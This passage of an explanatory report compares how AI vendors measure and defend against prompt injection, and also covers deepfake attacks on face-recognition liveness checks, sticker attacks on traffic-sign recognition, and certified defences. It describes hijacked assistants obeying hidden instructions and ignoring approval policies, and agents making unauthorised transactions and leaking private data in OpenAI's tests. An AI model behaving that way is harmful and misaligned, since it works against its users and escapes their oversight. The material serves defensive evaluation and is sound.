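The rise from 8.0% for Opus 4.5 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8 mostly reflects a harder test. VentureBeat, citing the Opus 4.8 system card of May 2026, reports a rate of 0.5% for that model with safeguards. The Opus 5 card lists 0.08% for the same model, or one success in 1,290 attempts. The later test used "auto mode", Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, which may explain the difference.

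No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode in any of the 129 scenarios. This is an excellent result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, attacks could still succeed in about 2% of scenarios. The red-teamers also seem to have developed the attacks on earlier models, so the test is more like Google's test with old attacks than its adaptive one. Some users also won't have auto mode on. In Claude Cowork, the product Anthropic used for the test, they would still have some protection, so their risk should be between 0% and 3.70%.

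A model's robustness in one setting is a poor guide to its robustness in another, so a company that wants a browser agent needs results from browser tests. Mythos 5 did badly in the browser test without safeguards, but attacks succeeded against it only 0.45% of the time in a coding test and 0.82% of the time when it operated a computer through its graphical interface.

Anthropic's results also complicate the claim that robustness involves no trade-off. Opus 4.8 was easier to attack than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. In the coding test, the attack success rate without safeguards rose from 2.34% to 7.03%. Anthropic explains that Opus 4.8 less often interrupted legitimate work because it mistook harmless content for an attack, and considers this a better balance. It gives no figures for these errors, but it evidently accepted more successful attacks in exchange for fewer false alarms.

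### Limiting what a hijacked assistant can do

All three companies combine training with system-level protections, which work in different ways. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully solved, and Shi and colleagues call adversarial training necessary but not sufficient.

Some defenses look for attacks. Anthropic's *probes* are small detectors that read the model's internal activity and flag incoming content that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions, so an attacker has to get past both.

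In the browser test, these safeguards reduced the attack success rate more than better training did. Moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut the rate from 31.5% to 3.70%, while turning on auto mode for Opus 4.8 cut it to 0.08%. But in the computer-use test, which used probes without auto mode, better training helped more. Moving to Opus 5 cut the rate from 7.14% to 0.54%, while adding probes to Opus 4.8 cut it only to 5.11%. Neither approach was better in both tests, which is a good argument for combining them.

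Other protections limit the damage from a successful attack. An assistant that can read email but not send it can't forward the user's messages by email, whatever an attacker writes. OpenAI recommends using Atlas in logged-out mode unless the task requires an account. A hijacked agent then can't use the user's email or bank account. OpenAI also recommends narrow requests, because broad ones like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed" make it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent.

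In terms of the break-even rule, training raises the share of attacks that a system stops, while limited permissions lower the loss from each attack that gets through. The surrounding software can enforce permissions even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. But limited permissions also restrict what the assistant can do. In logged-out mode, for example, it can't help someone with their inbox.

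Asking the user to confirm important actions is a compromise. The user would probably have stopped the resignation letter if they had seen it first. But this safeguard is weaker when the model decides when to ask. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy listing the actions that need approval, and relies on the model to follow it. A successful prompt injection might make the model ignore the policy, just as it makes the model ignore the user's request. If the software itself requires confirmation before any payment, the safeguard doesn't depend on the model following the policy.

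OpenAI has tested its policy on difficult workplace tasks that measured the model's own mistakes, not prompt injections. With the policy, the rate of harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol fell the most, from 38.0% to 7.4%. The policy did not reduce leaks of private data by GPT-6 Astra (4.3% without it and 4.5% with it). Confirmations also depend on the user reading them, and someone who has approved 50 harmless requests may well approve a harmful one that follows.

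CaMeL, a more ambitious design that some of the same Google researchers helped develop, treats the model as an untrusted component and tries to prevent prompt injection through the system around it. Shi and colleagues discuss combining it with adversarial training in the future, so their paper isn't evidence that Gemini uses it.

A company that buys an assistant usually can't retrain the model, but it can decide what the assistant may read and do. A sensible first step is to remove any permission the task doesn't need and require confirmation for payments and messages to strangers. The model's robustness matters most for the permissions that remain. Anthropic considers it especially dangerous to combine access to private data with the ability to act, because an attacker can then steal information as well as find it.

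### What the companies disclose

All three companies have published enough to show that they train deployed models on attacks, but they reveal different things about the results.

| | Google, for Gemini 2.5 | OpenAI, for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, for Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Step by step | In outline | Brief description, for an earlier model |
| Success rates for the model alone | By scenario and attack | Averages across many tests | By setting, with the number of scenarios broken |
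| Success rates with safeguards | With one added warning | In an outside test of GPT-6 Astra | By setting |
| Effect on ordinary use | One leaderboard score | A statement without scores | A statement without scores |

Google's paper is the most useful for copying the method, and it reports the 94.6% failure unusually openly. But it describes a model from 2025, so its numbers are a poor guide to the current Gemini. Anthropic's figures are the most useful to buyers because they show the effect of the safeguards separately.

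OpenAI used to disclose much less. VentureBeat criticised its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 for testing only one setting with attacks that the company already knew about. The GPT-6 Astra card covers more and includes outside results. It still reports internal results as the share of attacks resisted, and "99.79% robust" looks better at a glance than the equivalent statement that about one attack in 500 succeeds.

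Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards don't establish whether, or by how much, Opus 5 is more robust than GPT-6 Astra, because they report Gray Swan tests that used different sets of attacks. Opus 5 scored 2.0% within 15 attempts on Anthropic's set of 1,130 attacks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 8.5% on OpenAI's set of 1,810, some of them newer. OpenAI's set seems to be harder, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% on it and 20.0% on Anthropic's. Opus 5 was clearly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same attacks, even though Anthropic tested it without safeguards that the other companies' models may have had.

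These figures also go out of date quickly, and a new model can do worse than the one before it, as Opus 4.8 did compared with Opus 4.7. Resistance to jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers from a model, can also decline. According to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that this resistance had worsened while it was developing its next models, and adjusted them before release. A buyer who chose an assistant for its resistance to prompt injection should check the figures again whenever the vendor changes the model.

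## Protecting face recognition and driver assistance

Makers of face recognition and driver assistance systems mostly defend them with checks outside the model. There is much less public evidence that they train the model on attacks, as makers of AI assistants do. An attacker can hold up a photograph, wear a mask, put a sticker on a road sign, or replace the camera's video with a fake one. These attacks have little in common, so a check that stops one may do nothing against the others.

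### Checking that a live person is present

If a thief holds up a good photograph of an account holder, a face-matching model correctly reports a match, so a more robust matching model wouldn't help. Companies therefore add *presentation attack detection*, often called a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual order of the three steps an attacker has to get through: a liveness model examines the picture, a second step checks its quality, and then the system matches the face.

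Some apps ask the user to move in a certain way. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) describes another method, in which the phone's screen flashes a sequence of colours and the app checks that the face reflects them. Apple's Face ID relies on hardware. According to Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, it matches faces against depth information, which a flat photograph doesn't contain. Apple can do this because it designs both the camera and the software, while a bank's app has to work with whatever phone the customer owns.

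*Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-Spoofing Models* reports that liveness checks also catch a substantial number of the adversarial examples that researchers design against matching models. It then presents an attack that targets the matching and liveness models at once.

### How the standard measures a liveness check

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing presentation attack detection. VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* explains the standard's two main error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the attack success rate, meaning the share of attacks that the check accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users that the check rejects. Making a check stricter lowers APCER and raises BPCER.

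Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank can run its liveness check at a lenient setting (APCER 5%, BPCER 1%) or a strict one (APCER 1%, BPCER 4%). The table shows the outcomes of 100,000 checks at each setting.

| Share of checks that are attacks | Setting | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Lenient | 50 | 990 |
| 1% | Strict | 10 | 3,960 |
| 70% | Lenient | 3,500 | 300 |
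| 70% | Strict | 700 | 1,200 |

When attacks are rare, the strict setting turns away about 74 more customers for each extra attack it stops. When 70% of checks are attacks, it turns away one more customer for every three extra attacks it stops. The second case may be plausible. In *Finance companies fight back against AI deepfakes* (Lim, 2025), a manager at the payments company Ant International said that in some markets more than 70% of new enrolments may be deepfake attempts.

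The 2023 edition of the standard added a measure called RIAPAR, which ID R&D, a company that sells liveness checks, describes as essentially the rate of wrongly accepted attacks plus the rate of wrongly rejected users. This stops a vendor from advertising a perfect APCER achieved by rejecting almost everyone. But if the rates above held for the bank's complete system, RIAPAR would be 6% at the lenient setting and 5% at the strict one. The strict setting would score better however rare attacks were, so a buyer still needs an estimate of the attack share.

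An overall error rate can also obscure a weakness to one kind of attack. If a laboratory tries 90 printed photographs and 10 masks, and the system accepts five of the masks but none of the photographs, the overall APCER is only 5%, but the rate for masks is 50%. Buyers should therefore ask for the rate for each kind of attack. The standard also has no levels. VU Security points out that the "levels" in vendors' advertisements belong to the testing programme of iBeta, a private laboratory.

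The most important limit is that the standard covers only attacks at the capture device and excludes the security of the system as a whole (IEC, 2023). A product can therefore pass every test and still accept a fake video that bypasses the camera.

### Fraud against Chinese tax and payment systems

The two fraudsters who beat China's tax system used a false video of this kind. South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that they bought photographs on an online black market and animated them so that the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. Such a video would have passed a check that requires these movements. Their company's fake invoices totalled 500 million yuan, or about $76 million. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, says that the pair collected $77 million, but this seems to be the value of the invoices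 rather than the fraudsters' earnings, which are unknown.

Thefts from payment accounts have been much smaller. OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes a man in Nanjing who bought the personal data of 1.95 million people, got into 23 of their accounts and stole 15,996 yuan. He was sentenced to four and a half years in prison. In Changsha, a student who worked with fraud and money-laundering groups helped steal more than 50,000 yuan, according to OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026).

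The attacks are also cheap. BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* describes a case in which people who made moving faces from photographs paid 50 to 100 yuan for each one. A network in Qingdao produced more than 50,000 fake videos, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026). The OECD's summaries are machine-written, so the exact amounts are less reliable than those in a court record would be. Still, the method is the same across the cases, the latest of which is from August 2026.

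### What providers changed

In 2019, after a face-swapping app became popular in China, Alipay said that such technology could not trick its face payments, however realistic the photos were, and promised to compensate any victim in full, China Daily reported. By then, the tax fraudsters had been attacking a different system for about a year. Alipay's promise matters more than its claim because it gave the company a financial reason to invest in a defence.

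ZOLOZ, a brand of Alipay's parent, Ant Group, began work on deepfakes in 2019, when the main threat was people holding photos, videos or masks up to the camera. In April 2024 it launched ZOLOZ Deeper, which inspects the camera, the device and the network as well as the face, according to Pandaily's *Ant Group’s Tech Brand Launched “ZOLOZ Deeper” to Combat Deepfake Threats*. Alibaba Cloud's product documentation lists checks for modified operating systems, forged data and hijacked cameras.

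Those checks address the method the tax fraudsters used. The launch announcement doesn't mention their case, but AVID credits Ant Group's AI security team for its entry on the case, so the company knew about it. It is unknown what the tax authority changed in its own system.

A provider's software can also have simpler security flaws. *Living a Lie*, a 2024 security study, scanned 18,096 mobile apps and found 802 that used a known face recognition library. It reports that more than half of the libraries examined had weak security, which affected about 40% of the apps that relied on them. Attackers could exploit these flaws without making a deepfake, and training the model would not fix them.

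### Injected video in 2025 and 2026

Security companies call the tax fraudsters' method an *injection attack*. It scales better than holding a fake up to a camera. iProov (2023), which sells identity checks, explains that a person can present only one fake at a time, while software can automatically inject an unlimited number.

iProov's later figures suggest rapid growth. *Industrialized AI deception drives 1,151% surge in iOS-targeted injection attacks* (2026) reports that increase for the second half of 2025. But the headline finding includes no count, so the rise could be from 2 attacks to 25 or from 2,000 to 25,000. iProov also has an interest in the threat looking large.

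The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) examined 17 face-swapping tools and found that many were still imperfect, but some could already impersonate a person in real time well enough to undermine identity checks. A live face swap is harder to stop than the tax fraudsters' prerecorded video because the person using it can follow the app's instructions. SecurityBrief US's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) reports that iProov's own testers got injected deepfakes past liveness checks in a test environment.

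### Who says that they train against spoofing

Ant Group comes closest to describing adversarial training. Pandaily reports that one of the company's laboratories trained ZOLOZ Deeper on more than 300,000 fake samples it had generated, and that the product faces more than 20,000 simulated attacks a month. This is the company's own statement about a deployed product, so it is reasonable evidence that the model learned from generated attacks. It doesn't establish that the fakes were generated to exploit the model's current weaknesses, as they would be in adversarial training, and they may simply have been varied.

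According to the same announcement, no deepfake got through in the product's first month at a large Indonesian bank. A bank usually learns of a missed deepfake only when someone reports a theft, so a month is too short to confirm this.

Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017) describes an extra neural network "trained to spot and resist spoofing" with photos or masks, and the company's current security guide uses almost the same sentence. TechRadar's *Apple says iOS 15 makes it harder for hackers* reports that Apple improved these models in a later update, which shows that it maintains the defence. Apple clearly deploys a trained spoof detector, but the detector is separate from the matching model, which makes it a system-level defence. Apple's description gives neither error rates nor the kind of fakes used in training.

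Onfido, an identity-verification firm, says it can create 10,000 synthetic identity documents in 30 minutes to train and test its algorithms. This approach also uses generated fakes for training, but they are documents rather than faces.

### What adversarial training did for a liveness model

Cao and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese company Ping An Technology, tested adversarial training on a liveness model. Their attack changes the lighting on a printed portrait, which anyone watching would notice. In the best conditions for the attack, it got past the complete research system 88% of the time.

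They measured defences by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random genuine face as more genuine than a random fake. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Three existing kinds of adversarial training scored between 0.72 and 0.87 on ordinary images, while two other defences scored 0.97 and 0.98. When the test included the altered lighting, the three kinds of adversarial training fell to between 0.50 and 0.56, little better than guessing.

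The researchers then trained a model against their own attack. The model scored 0.86 on ordinary images and 0.79 on the mixture. The attack still got past the whole system 77% of the time, but it now needed more than 33,000 queries on average, and a limit on attempts would easily prevent that many. Adversarial training was therefore useful mainly alongside a system-level defence.

Two commercial liveness models resisted the attack far better than the research model. Across 500 photographs, the attack fooled one 10.6% of the time and the other 3.2%. These rates were low partly because the products often rejected a picture before it reached the liveness model, for example because the lighting was strange or the picture showed only the face. However, the researchers couldn't tune the attack to these products and chose the lighting at random, so a patient attacker might succeed more often.

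Cao and colleagues also surveyed 40 people who work in industry, and 78% considered conspicuous attacks like this more harmful than subtle ones. The respondents had just read about how well each attack performed, which probably influenced them, but half of them said customers had reported problems with conspicuous attacks.

### Stickers on road signs

Driver assistance has no comparable record of criminal attacks, so most of the evidence comes from experiments. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Later researchers who tested attacks on commercial cars each used only one car model.

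Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They agreed with the manufacturers not to identify the cars exactly, and say only that the four are among five models from 2023 or 2024: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

The researchers rebuilt three published attacks that use printed patterns to hide a sign from a camera. They designed each pattern on two research models and tried it on the cars, so these were transfer attacks. Two cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph speed limit signs, including one car that could read both. That made 30 combinations of attack, research model, car and sign. The researchers drove each car past each sign three times, at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure.

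The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations. Its overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested transfer between research models. But it succeeded every time in the other two combinations, both of which hid the stop sign from the same car. The average understates the risk for that car, since an attacker who tried all six stop-sign patterns would have found two that always worked.

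### How a car's memory changes the result

Wang and colleagues then found that some of the cars keep signs in memory. They showed a sign to a parked car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and drove on. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign at the right place.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach, because a single detection is enough for the car to remember it. A fake sign has to work only once. Suppose the approach contains *m* periods that are each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and that an attack succeeds in period *j* with probability *f<sub>j</sub>*. Wang and colleagues estimate the chances of success as

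$$P(\text{hide}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j \qquad\qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

If there are five periods and an attack works half the time in each, it will hide a real sign only 3% of the time (0.5⁵) but make the car detect a fake one 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). Research papers that average over all the camera's frames would report 50% for both.

The researchers applied these formulas to the three hiding attacks, using measurements from research models. Even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the attacks' success rates fell from 57% to 7%, from 87% to 45%, and from 48% to 5%. Memory raised the success rates of fake-sign attacks. One had an estimated success rate of 64% even when it had to transfer to unfamiliar models. Wang and colleagues didn't try fake signs on the four cars, so the low overall success rate they found applies only to hiding attacks.

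The formulas treat the periods as independent, which they probably aren't. A pattern that fools a model at 20 metres is also more likely to fool it at 15. Hiding attacks should therefore succeed more often than the formulas predict, and fake signs less often. In the road tests, every combination worked either every time or never.

Memory also can't explain all the results, because the car without memory resisted every attack and the car that the stickers fooled had it. The slow speed may have helped the cars too. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, which gives it many chances to detect a sign. At 30 mph, it takes less than four seconds.

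A carmaker could instead require several detections before the car trusts a sign. If the car needed three out of five, the fake sign's success rate in the example would fall from 97% to 50%, but the success rate for hiding a real sign would rise from 3% to 50%. The better choice depends on whether a missed stop sign or a false one is more dangerous.

### Why extra sensors help some systems more than others

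Depth sensing makes Face ID much harder to fool because it can detect that a photograph is flat. It doesn't help with a sticker on a road sign, because the sign keeps its shape, and radar can't read what is printed on it. Wang and colleagues found evidence that 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023 offered sign recognition. For 12 of the 13, the websites and manuals mentioned only a camera. A map of known speed limits would be a useful second source, but there is little public evidence that these brands use one for this purpose.

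The manuals also don't establish whether carmakers train their sign-recognition models on attacks, and this remains unknown. Wang and colleagues reported their results to all four manufacturers. They treated the cars as black boxes and tested no defences, so they couldn't tell why most of the attacks failed. The cars' models may be robust, or they may differ too much from the research models for the attacks to transfer.

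Companies have good reasons to prefer checks around the model. A provider can block a hijacked camera without retraining anything or lowering clean accuracy. A depth sensor works even against a photograph that nobody anticipated during training. The attacks that criminals actually use, such as an animated face, far exceed the small perturbation budgets for which researchers developed adversarial training.

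### Whether the checks are enough or attacks are rare

For driver assistance, the lack of reported attacks could mean either that the existing design is good enough or that hardly anyone has tried. The 28 failed combinations support the first explanation, as does the driver's ability to see a stop sign that the car has missed. The second is also possible because a thief can't make money from a missed stop sign, and a vandal who wants to cause a crash can simply cover or remove the sign, which fools human drivers as well. The one car that missed its stop sign every time makes the second explanation more plausible, because there is no evidence that anyone outside a laboratory exploited this serious weakness.

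This would be less reassuring if more cars acted on signs without a driver watching, because each attack would do more damage even if the number of attackers didn't rise. A carmaker could learn more than outsiders can by attacking its own model with full access to the weights, at normal road speeds, using both fake and hidden signs.

The explanation that attacks are rare is clearly wrong for face verification, because criminals profit from attacks and keep trying. The checks stop many attempts, but the continuing convictions in China show that some succeed. Adversarial training is not necessarily the best remedy. If the false video arrives through a hijacked camera, securing the phone addresses the problem more directly, and a better-trained liveness model mainly helps catch the fakes that still get through.

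## Certified defences and formal verification

Unlike a test, a certified defence covers every alteration within its stated limit, including ones nobody has thought of. Monotonic classifiers have this kind of guarantee by design. For other models, researchers mostly use randomised smoothing, which gives a statistical guarantee for almost any classifier, or bound propagation, which calculates how far a network's output can change.

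### How randomised smoothing works

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee for smoothing with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. They first train an image classifier on noisy pictures, since an ordinary one copes badly with noise. The smoothed classifier then handles each new picture in four steps:

1. It makes many copies of the picture and adds different random noise to each, with standard deviation σ.
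2. It runs the original classifier on every copy and counts the answers.
3. It returns the most common answer, or abstains if the vote is too close.
4. If the user wants a certificate, it calculates the radius *r* within which the answer can't change.

The formula for the radius is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here p<sub>A</sub> is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p<sub>B</sub> is the probability that it gets the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average. For example, 90% of the area under the curve lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ = 0.5, p<sub>A</sub> = 0.9 and p<sub>B</sub> = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

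The guarantee holds because an alteration shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the new copies mostly resemble the old ones and get the same answer. In the worst case that Cohen and colleagues identified, an alteration of size 0.3 would cut the leading answer's share from 90% to 75%, and one of size 0.64 would cut it to 50%, at which point the majority answer could change.

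The method measures an alteration by squaring the change to each colour value (on a scale from 0 to 1), adding the squares and taking the square root. Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker could change one colour value by 163 of its 255 steps, or 1,000 values by about five steps each. But a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and an attacker could change all of them equally by less than half a step each. The panda attack in the first section shifted every value by roughly one step. In a picture of this size, that is an alteration of about 1.5, so the certificate would not cover it.

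### What the repeated runs cost

The exact value of p<sub>A</sub> is unknown, so the method has to estimate it from the votes and allow for sampling error. If 90 of 100 copies agree, p<sub>A</sub> is at least 0.775 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.38. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the radius is 0.63.

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies of a picture for each certificate. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this took 110 seconds per picture. Answering without a certificate took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. At those speeds, a service that received a million pictures a day would need about 1,270 graphics processors to certify every answer, or two to answer without certificates. An ordinary classifier, which runs once per picture, would need one processor for about 25 minutes a day. Newer processors are faster, but a certificate still takes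 100,000 times as many runs as an ordinary classification. Doing the runs in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

A company could certify a set of test pictures once and use the 100-copy version for its customers, but the customers' pictures would then have no certificates of their own. That version also abstained on 12% of ordinary pictures, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can make it abstain more often by altering pictures so that the vote is nearly tied.

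More noise allows larger certificates but makes pictures harder to classify. The table gives the results on ImageNet. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly and certifies to at least the stated radius.

| Radius | Noise, σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
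| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

These figures are from 2019, so they are a better guide to the trade-off than to what current methods can achieve.

### Calculating the range of possible outputs

*Interval bound propagation* uses arithmetic instead of sampling. It starts with the range of values the attacker could give each input, then calculates a range for every neuron, layer by layer, up to the output.

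Suppose a toy network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons. One neuron calculates x₁ + x₂ and the other x₁ − x₂. Each then applies a ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's score is the sum of the two outputs minus 5, and it flags any input pair that scores above zero. For the pair (4, 1), the neurons output 5 and 3, so the score is 3 and the network flags the pair. The table shows what happens when an attacker can change x₁ and x₂ by up to 0.5 or up to 1 each.

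| | Budget of 0.5 | Budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3.5 to 4.5 | 3 to 5 |
| x₂ | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 2 |
| First neuron, x₁ + x₂ | 4 to 6 | 3 to 7 |
| Second neuron, x₁ − x₂ | 2 to 4 | 1 to 5 |
| Score, calculated from the neurons' ranges | 1 to 5 | −1 to 7 |
| Score, true range | 2 to 4 | 1 to 5 |

With a budget of 0.5, the calculated range of scores stays above zero, which proves that the attacker can't evade detection. With a budget of 1, the range includes negative scores, so the method can't certify the input, even though no alteration of that size would evade detection.

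The calculated range is twice as wide as the true one because the method treats the neurons as independent. The first neuron is lowest when x₂ is low, and the second is lowest when x₂ is high, but x₂ can't be both at once. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) uses a similar example to explain the problem.

In a deeper network, each layer starts with ranges that are already too wide and widens them further. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this by replacing tighter bounds with intervals inside some networks. The final bounds barely changed in a network with two layers but were off by as much as 5.6 with four layers and 792 with six.

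One remedy is to train the network so that its intervals stay narrow. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, did this by adding the worst case within the intervals to the training loss. The calculation takes only about as long as running the network twice. But *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) reports that the training is sensitive to its settings, and that finding good ones for a new data set can take extensive experiments. A company would also have to retrain a finished model to apply this remedy.

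### Why large networks are harder to verify

Better methods of calculating bounds track how each neuron depends on the original inputs. In the toy network, this would show that x₂ cancels out and that the score is 2x₁ − 5. Tracking these dependencies takes much more memory. In a test by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, a network with one very wide hidden layer had about 4 GB of weights but needed almost 27 GB to verify. Splitting the work between two processors halved the memory each one needed.

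Even these bounds can be too loose to settle a question. A *complete* verifier therefore splits the problem into cases, according to whether each ReLU passes its value on or replaces it with zero. Within each case the network is linear and easy to check, but a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can usually rule out most of them without checking each one. However, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

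An annual competition gives an idea of the current limits of formal verification. The table lists some of the networks that researchers tried to verify in the 2026 contest, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
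| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The contest can include a large network such as VGG16 because some of the problems set for it are narrow. Its 18 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. Each problem concerns one photograph, so a solution proves nothing about other photographs.

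The vision transformers share the basic design of large language models, but the researchers who supplied them had to cut them down to two or three layers. They also allowed the attacker to change each colour value by at most one step. These models classify only 60% to 62% of unaltered CIFAR10 photographs correctly, compared with 93% for the ordinary model that Eykholt and colleagues tested.

Verification tools are becoming easier to build. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, was built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Better tools will extend the limits of verification, but they also have to account for rounding. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds its calculations, so an input very close to the decision boundary may get a different answer in practice.

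Language models are even harder to verify. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try every input. The paper recommends proving properties of narrower sets of inputs that follow formal rules. This approach could suit an assistant that accepts only a few fixed commands, but not one that reads email from strangers.

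Verification also requires defining what to prove. An engineer can describe a dangerous approach by another aircraft with five numbers, but nobody has a formula for every picture that contains a pedestrian or every email that tries to manipulate an assistant. For images, researchers therefore usually prove something about small changes to particular photographs.

### Whether certification makes a model secure

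Cullen and colleagues argue that certification doesn't yet provide security and may even reduce it. They note that a certificate proves only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that ignored its input and always gave the same answer, with a probability of 0.75, could certify every input and still be wrong about most of them.

This is true, but certified accuracy accounts for it by counting only correct answers. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the constant classifier would have a certified accuracy of about 0.1%. The problem is more serious once the model is in use, because nobody knows the right answers.

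Cullen and colleagues also point out that an attacker's altered input can receive a certificate. Suppose a model certifies a picture of a stop sign to a radius of 0.64, and an attacker makes a change of size 2. The model may then classify the altered picture as a speed limit sign and certify that answer to 0.64 as well. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable information a company can act on is the absence of a certificate.

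That conclusion is too strong when there is a limit on how much the attacker can change a picture. Suppose the limit is 0.5, and the model's answer for the picture it receives is certified within a radius of 0.64. The original picture is at most 0.5 away, so the model would have given it the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, but the attacker didn't cause the mistake. A certificate can therefore rule out a successful attack, but it doesn't show whether anyone attempted one.

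The disagreement is therefore about whether anything forces attackers to stay within the limit. Usually nothing does for photographs, and phishers who crop a logo or people who wear printed glasses ignore the limits researchers set. Cullen and colleagues add that most certificates don't cover rotating or shifting a picture, and that a certificate based on one measure of change may give little protection against an attacker who is limited in another way.

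But a company can sometimes use a system-level defence to enforce the limit that a certificate assumes, which makes the certificate valuable. Suppose a factory has two temperature sensors and rejects their readings whenever they differ by more than two degrees. An attacker who controls one sensor then has to keep its reading within two degrees of the other's. If the factory can certify its model over that whole range, no false reading that passes the check can change the model's output.

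Certificates could also help attackers. If attackers know that a picture has a certificate of 0.64, they can skip all smaller alterations and start their search further out. Cullen and colleagues base this point on their own earlier work. It is plausible, since researchers used the scores that Proofpoint attached to emails to get past its model. However, anyone who has the model's weights can calculate the certificates themselves, and a company can hide them from everyone else. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access, so the risk is a reason to keep certificates private rather than to avoid using them.

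Finally, they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead companies to neglect other protection. They accept that even partial protection can improve security, but expect the false confidence to outweigh the benefit. This is the least well supported part of their argument, and they offer no evidence that companies have reacted this way. A buyer can reduce the risk by asking which alterations a certificate covers, what prevents attackers from making others, and what share of realistic inputs the model both certifies and classifies correctly.

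### Whether any product uses a certified defence

It is unknown whether any commercial product uses randomised smoothing or bound propagation to resist attackers. None of the companies discussed so far reports doing so. Cullen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that certification research had "remained at low levels of technology readiness" and called for code that companies could use in production. That is an expert judgement rather than a survey of products, so a company could be using these methods without disclosing it.

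Microsoft's use of monotonic classifiers in Defender is the closest documented case to a deployed certified defence. These classifiers guarantee that adding features to a file cannot lower its malware score. They need only one run per file, whereas randomised smoothing needs many.

### Proving how a collision-avoidance network behaves

The best-known attempts to verify neural networks for a real task come from aviation. ACAS X is a family of systems that warn aircraft of possible collisions, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. The systems look up their advice in very large tables, and researchers trained networks as a compact replacement for the ACAS Xu tables.

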